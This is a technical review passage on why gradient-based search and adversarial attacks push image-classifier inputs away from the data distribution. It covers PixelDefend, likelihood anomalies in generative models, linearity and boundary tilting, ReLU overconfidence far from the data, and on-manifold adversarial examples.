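They expected adversarial examples to have much lower density than real images, and thought this would also explain why the examples transfer between networks. Classifiers trained on the same dataset have all seen few images from low-density regions, so they may all make mistakes there.

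The team trained the PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images only. They then altered test images with four adversarial methods and with random noise, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The adversarial methods used a ResNet classifier with 92% accuracy, and the PixelCNN had no information about that classifier or about the methods. To judge an image x′, the team ranked its density among those of the N training images:

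p-value = (1 + number of training images with density ≤ p(x′)) / (N + 1)

If x′ comes from the same distribution as the training images, every rank is about equally likely. The ranks of unaltered test images were spread almost evenly. The altered images had systematically lower densities, although people could barely see the changes. The difference was clearest for methods that made larger changes, but it was also significant for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which are designed to make small ones.

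The random noise served as a control, and it showed that low density alone does not make a classifier fail. Of 10,000 unaltered test images, 175 had more than 4.5 bits per dimension. With added noise, 9,874 did. By this measure nearly all the noisy images had left the training distribution, but the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%. Song and colleagues attribute this robustness to the network's design, since the data do not guarantee it. To show this, they described a classifier that copies the ResNet below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random above it. By their calculation, it would score about 90.6% on unaltered images and 11.0% on noisy ones.

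The team also tried to repair altered images by moving them back towards the data before classification. They called this purification. The goal is to find the image x* that solves

maximise p(x*) subject to |x*_i − x_i| ≤ ε_defend for every pixel value i

where ε_defend limits how far each pixel value may move. A standard gradient-based optimiser did badly, and from most starting points it even lowered the density. PixelDefend instead uses a greedy procedure. It goes through the image in the PixelCNN's order and replaces each pixel value with the most probable one in the allowed range, given the values that it has already replaced. The limit on each change is essential. Song and colleagues note that with a very large ε_defend, every image would turn into the same most probable image. As the Gaussian shows, such an image need not resemble any real one.

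With ε_defend set to 16, the ResNet's accuracy under the strongest attack of size 8 rose from 0% to 46%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92% to 85%. Combined with a simple form of adversarial training, PixelDefend reached 69%. The attacks in these tests targeted the classifier without its purifier. The team also tried to attack the whole system, but the gradient vanished on its way back through the purification steps. They spent about 10 hours making 100 attack images, none of which worked, and invited others to try.

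*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack on PixelDefend that runs the real purifier on each image but replaces it with a simpler, differentiable approximation when calculating the gradient. At the same limit of 8 levels per pixel value, this attack cut the accuracy of a classifier with PixelDefend to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier that had undergone a stronger form of adversarial training did not make the classifier more robust. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that another attack, SPSA, also defeated PixelDefend.

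The defence's failure does not refute the density measurements. Images made to fool an ordinary classifier had low density under the PixelCNN. But those attacks were not designed to avoid low density, so the measurements cannot show that every adversarial example has it. An attacker who knows about the density model can search for images that fool the classifier without having low density.

### Foreign images with higher likelihood

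PixelDefend's ranking also assumes that unusual images have low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that such images may have high density instead. The team trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). Glow is a model that uses a reversible function to convert images into Gaussian random numbers. They then measured the likelihood (the density under the trained model) of images from other sources. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, so lower figures mean higher likelihood.

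| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from another dataset | 2.389 (house numbers) | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| Image of a single brightness | 0.589 (grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The house numbers come from a dataset of street photographs called SVHN. The model trained on animals and vehicles gives them a negative log-likelihood about one bit per dimension lower than that of its own test images. Over 3,072 dimensions, this corresponds to a density about 10^994 times higher. The team found the same pattern with a PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder, another type of generative model. The pattern was present throughout training and remained when the team averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained models. But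 a model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than its own data.

Part of the explanation is statistical. Let x₀ be the average image, and suppose that the training data p* and the foreign data q share this average. A second-order approximation of log p around x₀ then gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ · Tr(∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p*))

where Σ_q and Σ_p* describe how much each dataset varies around the average. If log p curves downwards at x₀, as a peak does, then data that vary less receive a higher likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 images but vary less in all three colour channels. For a simplified version of Glow, the team calculated that the difference favours the house numbers whatever weights the model has learned. They confirmed the role of variance by moving pixel values closer to grey, which raised the likelihood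 of images from both datasets.

Likelihood therefore penalises static very heavily but not blandness. A likelihood test would probably detect the noisy fooling images that were evolved pixel by pixel. The smooth, regular patterns made with CPPNs would be harder to detect, since some of them might well have a higher likelihood than photographs. A search that maximised likelihood alone would end at something like a plain grey image.

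### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed the typical set as an explanation for this problem in their 2019 paper. They point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers, even though house numbers have a higher likelihood. Such images would be like points near the centre of the Gaussian, where the density is high but samples do not fall. Other researchers had considered this explanation and decided it was not a crucial factor.

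The 2019 paper turns the idea into a test that compares the average of −log p(x) over a batch of M images with the average over the training set. The test flags the batch if the difference is too large in either direction. The threshold was set by repeatedly drawing batches from real images kept out of training and measuring how much the average varied. The table shows how often the test flagged batches of images from other datasets. The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of batches from the model's own dataset.

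| Glow trained on | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test needs batches to work well, which limits its value for activation maximisation, where a researcher usually wants to judge one image at a time. It also fails for some pairs of datasets. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gives images of letters almost the same range of likelihoods as images of clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letter images. For a Glow model trained on photographs of faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of new face photographs was.

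The Gaussian shows why such failures are possible. The point with a first coordinate of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else lies exactly on the shell, so it satisfies the definition of typicality, but no sample will look like it. Nearly all real inputs have a typical likelihood, but unrealistic inputs can have one too.

Other ways of using a density model do better on the standard test case, CIFAR-10 against house numbers. One method divides an image's likelihood by its likelihood under a second model, which learns only background statistics from perturbed images. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that this ratio correctly ranks a random pair of images, one from each dataset, about 93% of the time. The paper's own three detectors did better. They use the score, the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image, which diffusion models, a common type of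 image generator, learn to estimate. The value of p(x) alone therefore leaves out information about realism that a generative model can supply.

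## Why optimisation leaves the data and still scores highly

Knowing that optimised inputs differ from real data does not explain how a search reaches them, or why the network responds so strongly when it does. The usual explanation combines four claims:

1. Nearly all of the input space is far from the data.
2. Training determines what a network does only near the data.
3. Elsewhere, the network's responses are not low by default.
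4. Gradient ascent moves in whatever direction raises the target, whether or not real data vary in that direction.

If all four are true, an unconstrained search should usually leave the data and still find high scores. The argument does not depend on units that represent several concepts at once or on features that people cannot see, although both may add to the problem.

The counts of possible images given earlier support the claim about the size of the input space. Similarly, a small step in a random direction from a real CIFAR-10 image has on average 93% of its squared length in the 2,856 directions along which photographs hardly vary. The remaining claims need more argument, and the one about training is too strong.

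### A classifier labels the whole input space

Nguyen and colleagues note that their network could have given unrecognisable images a low confidence for every class. Their leading hypothesis for why it did not is that the network was a discriminative model, which learns only p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. Training minimises the sum of −log p(y|x) over the training examples. This sum has no term for p(x) and does not include inputs outside the training set, yet the trained classifier assigns probabilities to every possible input.

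The region that a discriminative classifier assigns to a class may be much larger than the area that the examples of the class occupy. The classifier can assign very high confidence to an image deep inside the region, far from any boundary with another class, even if no real image is anywhere near it. A generative model of images and labels together would also estimate p(x), the probability of the image itself, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest discounting the confidence when p(x) is low. They could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

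A one-dimensional example shows what the hypothesis gets right. Suppose that class A clusters around −1 and class B around 1, and that a classifier has learned

p(B|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4x))

The model's confidence in B is 98.2% at x = 1, in the middle of the examples of B. At x = 10, where there are no data, it rises to within one part in 10^17 of 100%.

A generative model can give the same answer. If the classes are equally common and each is a Gaussian with variance 0.5, Bayes' rule gives exactly the formula above. Only the density indicates that x = 10 is far from the data, because it is about 10^35 times lower there than at x = 1. Learning p(x) is therefore not enough if the model doesn't use it to compute the label and its confidence.

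Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a generative model, the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which classified MNIST digits with an error of 0.88%. Adversarial changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 97.5%. They concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resistant. But they tested only the model's classifications, so the result does not refute the proposal to discount confidence when p(x) is low. A different problem for that proposal is that a density model may assign high density to strange images, as the experiments with house numbers showed.

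A discriminative model has no term for p(x), so it can be highly confident away from the data, but it could also give every class the same probability there. Its confidence there depends on the kind of function the network computes.

### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Consider a unit whose activation is w·x, a weighted sum of n inputs. A change η to the input gives

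w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose that no single input may change by more than ε. The activation then rises most if every input changes by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. This change is η = ε·sign(w), and it raises the activation by

ε·Σ|w_i| = ε·m·n

where m is the average size of the weights.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If every weight has size 0.02 and every pixel value changes by 0.01, which is less than three brightness levels out of 255, the weighted changes add up to 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.61 when each change has the same sign as its weight. With random signs, they mostly cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.02 × 0.01 × √3072 = 0.011. The aligned sum is about 55 times as large, and this ratio grows as the square root of the number of inputs.

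Deep networks are not linear as a whole, but many of their parts nearly are. A common choice is the ReLU, the function that changes negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose such functions because they make networks easier to train. They therefore expected an attack that treats the whole network as linear to work. This attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates the gradient of the training loss J at a real image once and then changes every pixel by the full amount:

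η = ε·sign(∂J/∂x)

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, which people can still read. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87% of images at ε = 0.1.

These results support the linear account because a single gradient would be a poor guide to such a large step if the loss changed erratically. Goodfellow and colleagues also shifted one digit by varying amounts in the direction of the attack and recorded the logits. The logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of step sizes. The wrong answers therefore filled a broad region, with no sign of small pockets.

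The linear account may also explain why different networks make the same mistakes. If each network resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data, their weights should point in similar directions. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, whereas random choices among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time.

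This agreement shows that training affects a network's behaviour far from the data as well as near it. If behaviour far from the data were arbitrary, averaging several networks should cancel much of it. But an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those made to fool just one member. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three ImageNet networks with different designs, and an evolutionary algorithm still found fooling images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. The data thus strongly influence how a network extrapolates, but they do not make it extrapolate towards low confidence.

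### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin object that the calculation for a linear unit leaves out the growth of w·x. More inputs make w·η larger, but they also make w·x larger if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio of the two then stays constant, so a higher dimension should not make a classifier easier to fool.

To illustrate this, they enlarged the MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) at each size, and both had an error of 2.7%. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits took a change with a total length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have more than 50 times as many pixels.

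The experiment shows that the number of pixels alone does not explain the problem. But the extra pixels came from interpolation, so apart from a little added noise, the larger images do not vary in any new ways. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about inputs in which many directions carry almost no signal.

A second example shows that a linear classifier with many inputs can be free of adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made 100×100 images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. An SVM learned weights near zero for the left half and equal weights for the right half. Moving a black-sided image along the gradient turns its right half grey and then white, so the label changes only when the image comes to look like the other class. Being linear in 10,000 dimensions did not make the classifier vulnerable, because its weights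 matched the visible difference between the classes.

Their own explanation, which they call boundary tilting, is that the boundary between two classes can pass very close to the data without causing errors on real inputs. Suppose that Gaussian data have a variance of 1 along one direction and one millionth along another, and that the line perpendicular to the boundary lies 9° from the high-variance direction. Tilting the boundary until this angle is 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data, so accuracy on real data would hardly change. But for a point one unit from the centre along the high-variance direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. The shortest path from that point to the boundary now runs almost entirely along the direction in which real data barely vary.

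Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-noise images with completely random ones. An SVM with regularisation, which here limits how closely it fits each example, learned a weight vector only about 3° from the line between the average images of the two classes. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted all the training images, including the random ones, but the angle grew to 87° and barely visible changes could fool it. On the 3s and 7s, the angle ranged from about 4° with strong regularisation to 83° with weak regularisation, and accuracy on new digits was highest at a level in between.

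They also produced an extreme case by rescaling the MNIST data so that every principal component had the same variance. Numerical errors had left a tiny variance in some components that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified it. An SVM trained on the rescaled data had an error of only 1.5%, but a change with a length of about 10^−18 in the original pixels could change its answer.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks undergo a non-linear version of the same process, but they did not test this. Their account is more compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' account than the dispute suggests. The sum of small effects explains how an unnoticeable change can move an activation a long way once the network has weights along low-variance directions, and boundary tilting gives one reason why it has such weights.

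### Weights that training leaves unchanged

In the experiment with the 3s and 7s, the SVM's boundary never tilted along directions in which the training images did not vary at all, because doing so could not improve its fit to the training data. Melamed and colleagues show that neural networks can have substantial weights in such directions, because training starts from random weights and does not remove them.

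They analyse a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

N(x) = Σ u_i · max(w_i·x, 0)

Inputs have d dimensions, but all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ directions unused. Training changes only the vectors w_i, whose entries start as Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/d. The output weights u_i stay fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m.

For a training input x, the gradient that determines how w_i changes is

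∂N/∂w_i = u_i·x if unit i is active, and 0 if it is not

A unit is active if w_i·x is positive. Every update to w_i is a sum of multiples of training inputs, which all lie in P. The part of w_i perpendicular to P therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. It also doesn't affect the training loss, because for any training input x, w_i·x depends only on the part of w_i inside P.

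Once an input leaves P, these leftover weights start to count. Let x₀ be any input in P and let k be the number of units active for it. The perpendicular part of the gradient ∂N(x₀)/∂x is a sum of k random vectors, so its length is easy to predict. Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16),

‖perpendicular part of ∂N(x₀)/∂x‖ ≥ √(kℓ / 2md)

The bound increases with the share of active units, k/m, and with the share of directions the data do not use, ℓ/d.

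As a rough illustration, suppose that CIFAR-10 lay entirely within its first 216 principal components. Then 2,856 of the 3,072 directions would be unused. With half the units active, the bound would be √(0.5 × 2,856 / (2 × 3,072)), or about 0.48, and the chance that the random initial weights violate it would be less than 1 in 10^77.

A gradient of 0.48 is moderate at this size. If the pixel values are typically about 1, an image has a length of about 55. Reducing an output of 5 to zero would take a perpendicular change of length 10 if the gradient stays constant. That is nearly a fifth of the image's length, so it would probably be visible. As the dimension grows, the required change becomes a smaller fraction of the image's length, because that length increases with √d while the bound depends only on the two shares.

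A large gradient alone does not prove that a label will change, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that a change of suitable length and sign along a single direction perpendicular to P alters the label of any input in P. This result requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden units for the CIFAR-10 figures. They call the requirement a technical limitation of their proof.

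Two simple changes to training reduce the effect. Starting with smaller random weights shrinks the perpendicular gradient in proportion. If the weights start with a variance of 1/(2d²) instead of 1/d, that gradient is at most 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. Weight decay multiplies the unused weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. With typical values of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the unused weights fall to 37% of their initial size after 20,000 steps and to 0.7% after 100,000.

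The theorems cover only a flat subspace, a network with two layers of weights, and training that leaves the output layer fixed. Outside these conditions, Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer moved the boundary further away in the unused directions and made almost no difference within the data subspace. The case of a curved data manifold remains open. A direction perpendicular to a curved surface at one image may lie along it at another, and training then does change the weights in that direction.

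Leftover weights also cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because many adversarial and fooling images transfer between networks. Two networks that start from different random weights have unrelated leftovers, so a direction that exploits one network's leftovers should have no systematic effect on the other. What the networks learned from their shared data is a more plausible explanation for the images that transfer.

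### Confidence far from the data

Adversarial examples stay close to real images, but a search that starts from noise may never come near one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the network's confidence approaches certainty as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. For any given input, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. As long as this pattern of active and inactive units stays the same, the network computes an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

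f(x) = Vx + a

Each pattern corresponds to a region of the input space with flat sides, and there are finitely many such regions. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that has left a region cannot enter it again. Since the line can change region only finitely many times, it must eventually stay in one region for good. From then on, the logit of class k is

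f_k(αx) = α·(v_k·x) + a_k

where v_k is the row of V that belongs to class k. The logits now change at constant rates, and the one with the highest rate pulls ahead of all the others without limit. With two classes and a lead that grows by 0.5 for each unit of α, the confidence is about 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical rows in V, which would be very unusual in a trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger.

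The result applies directly to networks built from ReLUs, convolutions and ordinary pooling. It does not cover networks that divide activations by a quantity calculated from the input, as most transformers do. It also concerns only whichever class has the highest score. The logit of one chosen class, or the activation of one hidden unit, may fall along a given line, so a search has to find a line along which it rises.

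For images, the main limitation is that pixel values are bounded. If they must lie between 0 and 1, αx soon stops being an image. To test whether this matters in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform random noise by α until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped out-of-range pixel values to the nearest valid value. Each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images. At α = 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to their maximum, so these inputs, though valid images, look nothing like photographs.

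Both experiments involve some search for high confidence, so testing whether responses are high by default requires inputs that nobody has optimised. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST. For 98.35% of them, the network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit, and its confidence in these answers averaged 92.8%. But about two thirds of the pixel values in this noise are outside the range 0 to 1, which makes the result less relevant to real images.

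Hein and colleagues kept their noise within the valid range. They either scrambled the pixels of training images or drew random values, then blurred the result and restored the contrast. They also optimised each noise image to raise the network's confidence, changing its pixels by up to 0.3. The table gives the average probability of the most probable class.

| Network trained on | Real test images | Noise | Optimised noise |
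|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

A network with no preference among ten classes would give each of them 10%. Confidence on ordinary noise is lower than on real images in every row, but still well above 10%, so responses are "not low by default". The search needs only a few high-scoring inputs near its starting point, and in these networks it found them almost every time. Hein and colleagues also propose a training method that lowers confidence on such inputs.

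A different kind of network shows that this behaviour is not inevitable. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each unit responds to inputs near a particular point and its response fades with distance. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an RBF network did not assign more than 50% to any digit for any of their Gaussian noise images. It did misclassify 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its confidence in those mistakes averaged only 1.2%. (This network gives each class a separate probability, so the probabilities need not add up to one.)

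Hein and colleagues proved a corresponding result for RBF networks with a softmax. If K is the number of classes, every class has a probability within ε of 1/K when the distance r from the input to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

Here γ determines how quickly the units' responses fade, and A measures how much the classes' weights differ. With γ = 1, A = 10 and ten classes, every probability is between 9% and 11% once r exceeds 2.2.

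An RBF network is also discriminative, with no term for p(x). The hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues is therefore incomplete, because it does not explain why some discriminative models lose confidence away from the data and others gain it. The difference arises because linear parts keep extrapolating as inputs move away from the data, while RBF units stop responding. However, RBF units do not generalise well. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep networks with units of this kind, every version that resisted adversarial changes did badly even on its training data.

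### What a step of gradient ascent gains

The claim about gradient ascent nearly restates the update rule, which moves the input along each direction in proportion to that direction's effect on f. Whether this takes the search away from the data depends on what share of the gradient lies in directions in which the data vary.

Consider a target with a weight of 2 on one direction in which the data vary and a weight of 0.1 on each of 2,500 perpendicular directions that the data never use:

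f = 2s + 0.1·(t₁ + t₂ + … + t₂₅₀₀)

No unused direction has more than a twentieth of the effect of s. With a step size of η, the first step changes s by 2η and each t by 0.1η, which raises f by

η · (2² + 2,500 × 0.1²) = η · (4 + 25) = 29η

The unused directions contribute 25/29 of the gain, or 86%. The input moves 2η along the data and 5η away from them. A step of the same length along the data direction alone would raise f by only 10.8η, compared with 29η. Gradient ascent therefore leaves the data because that is the fastest way to raise this target. With a weight of 0.1 on each, 400 unused directions would be enough to account for half of the gain.

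How the search measures the size of a step also matters. If s and each t are separate pixels and every pixel may change by at most ε, the best step raises f by 2ε + 250ε, and the unused directions contribute more than 99% of that increase. Many tiny weights are even more effective under this per-pixel limit, which the fast gradient sign method uses.

Real networks are not linear, but a single gradient step can still be very effective. When a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 was given 1,000 images of Gaussian noise, about half of its confident answers were "frog" and none were "truck" or "airplane". Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step from such noise towards a chosen class. The step succeeded every time for trucks and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. The average success rate over all ten classes was 75.3%. They caution that the method may work less well with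 more classes, because a step may also raise the score of another class.

The direction of ascent does not always lead away from the data. In Tanay and Griffin's images with a black or white half, the gradient points from one class of real images to the other, because the classifier has almost no weight in any other direction. If weight decay reduced the 2,500 small weights in the example from 0.1 to 0.001, the unused directions would contribute less than 0.1% of the gain, and the search would move almost entirely along s. It would still go past the largest value of s in real data, because f keeps rising beyond it.

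## Evidence that low probability is not the whole explanation

If adversarial examples exist only because a search leaves the data distribution, they should disappear when the search stays within it. Since p(x) is unknown for real photographs, the clearest tests use data whose distribution the researchers defined.

### Errors on a known distribution

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A classifier must predict which sphere a point lies on. The density is uniform on each sphere, so all points on the same sphere are equally probable.

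A ReLU network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points and then made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack restricted to the data spheres still found errors close to most starting points. Each step moved a point in the direction that raised the network's loss, then rescaled the point to its original length to return it to its sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

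These errors have typical probability density and lie exactly on the data manifold. They are improbable only in that random sampling would almost never produce them.

Geometry explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. A single coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere and that all its errors form a cap around one pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them farthest from other points. The cap begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, at a height of 0.104. Most points have a height near zero, so they are only about 0.1 away from the cap. In general, if μ is the share of the sphere that a classifier gets wrong, the average distance d to the nearest error satisfies, approximately,

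d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is 0.23. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were all close to the limit.

One of these designs shows how such an accurate network can still have errors nearby. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ α_i z_i² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is right everywhere only if all 500 coefficients α_i are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out at a random point, but an attack can move the point along the axes where those effects are largest.

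It is unclear how far this result applies to images. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so the data vary in almost every direction, whereas photographs vary in few. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 10 to 90 dimensions, their attack found no errors, though some may have existed.

The limit does not explain the vulnerability of digit classifiers either. The team constructed a set of inputs that contains 1% of MNIST digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary convolutional network with an error of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so its test error alone does not explain why they were so close. The team also described a set that contains 0.01% of the digits but is only 0.084 away on average, because its boundary cuts across a direction in which digits hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin call this pattern boundary tilting.

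### Searching inside a generator

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used a manifold with far fewer dimensions. They randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. A differentiable program drew the images, so they could attack a classifier by changing the program's settings as well as by changing the pixels.

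The pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. To find out where the altered images lay, the team looked for the settings that would draw the closest image to each altered image. This was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle, as the off-manifold explanation predicts.

For the second attack, let z be the settings that produce an image, dec the drawing program and f the classifier. The team looked for a change ζ that solves

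maximise loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) subject to |ζ_i| ≤ 0.3 for every setting i

where y is the correct label. Every image this search can produce is on the manifold. It also found misclassified letters, although they were much harder to find, and the changes looked like ordinary shifts and rotations.

Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the error on test images fell and the attack through the settings succeeded less often, but the pixel attack's success rate hardly changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors that a search happens to find. Kindermans and Staats's results on curve images fit this conclusion, since their classifier had a very large training set and attacks through the drawing settings rarely fooled it.

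For real images, the team had to replace the drawing program with generators trained on each class. The search then removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and the collar of a pullover. A learned manifold only approximates the true one, so images found this way may still be off-manifold. Stutz and colleagues accept that some of their images, including an irregular "A", are not strictly on the true manifold, and that most of the faces were not very realistic. The search may even favour such images, because it rewards only the classifier's mistakes and does not penalise settings at which the generator draws badly. This doubt does not apply to the spheres or to the letters drawn by the program, where the researchers knew the manifold exactly.

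*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds of attack on larger datasets. The table gives the accuracy under attack for ordinary networks and for robust networks, which had been trained on pixel attacks.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, pixel attack | Ordinary network, generator attack | Robust network, pixel attack | Robust network, generator attack |
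|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

According to the paper's abstract, on-manifold attacks succeed more often. For ordinary networks, these figures support that claim only on CIFAR-10. The robust networks show a large difference, but the two attacks differ in size because the limit on the generator attack applies to the generator's internal code, where a small change can alter the image greatly.

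In a further experiment, Xiao and colleagues restricted an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier to either the 500 principal components along which a class varies most or the 500 along which it varies least, keeping the size of the changes equal. Accuracy fell from 92% to 12% in the first case and to 22% in the second. The classifier is therefore also vulnerable in directions along which photographs vary a lot. This is weaker evidence about the manifold itself, because a flat 500-dimensional space contains many images that no camera would take.

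The on-manifold results imply that activation maximisation can end at an input that the network misclassifies, even if the search is restricted to realistic inputs on the data manifold. This should happen more often if the network generalises badly.

### Predictive features that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) asked what a network responds to when a tiny change to an input alters its answer. They defined a feature as any function g from an input to a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. A non-robust feature is useful on real data but not under attack. They argued that real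 images contain many non-robust features and that networks learn them because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

The main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain useful features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a class t at random and change the image slightly until the classifier labels it t.
3. Give the altered image the label t. To a person, most of these labels are now wrong, so a picture of a dog may have the label "cat".
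4. Train a new network from scratch on only these altered images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original data scored 95.3%.

Because the label t was random, it had almost no relation to what a person would see in the altered image. In a second version, t was always the class after the true one in a fixed order. A network that relied on what people see would have learned to predict the next class and been wrong on every test photograph. The new network still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the small changes. Those changes contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of class t.

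This finding contradicts the idea that a network's response to an adversarial change is always meaningless. It is compatible with the off-manifold explanation, because an altered image can contain patterns that help to identify real photographs and still have low density as a whole. If the same holds for activation maximisation, an image that looks like static may contain such patterns, and other networks trained on the same data should often respond to it. The evidence on fooling images is mixed, since AlexNet gave the intended label to far more of GoogLeNet's evolved images than chance would predict, but only to a minority. The relabelling experiment also started from photographs, so it does not show what a search from noise would find.

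### Features that share directions

Another account concerns how a network stores its features. Suppose that a layer with n units represents k features, each as a direction f_i of length 1. Its activations are then

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_k f_k + b

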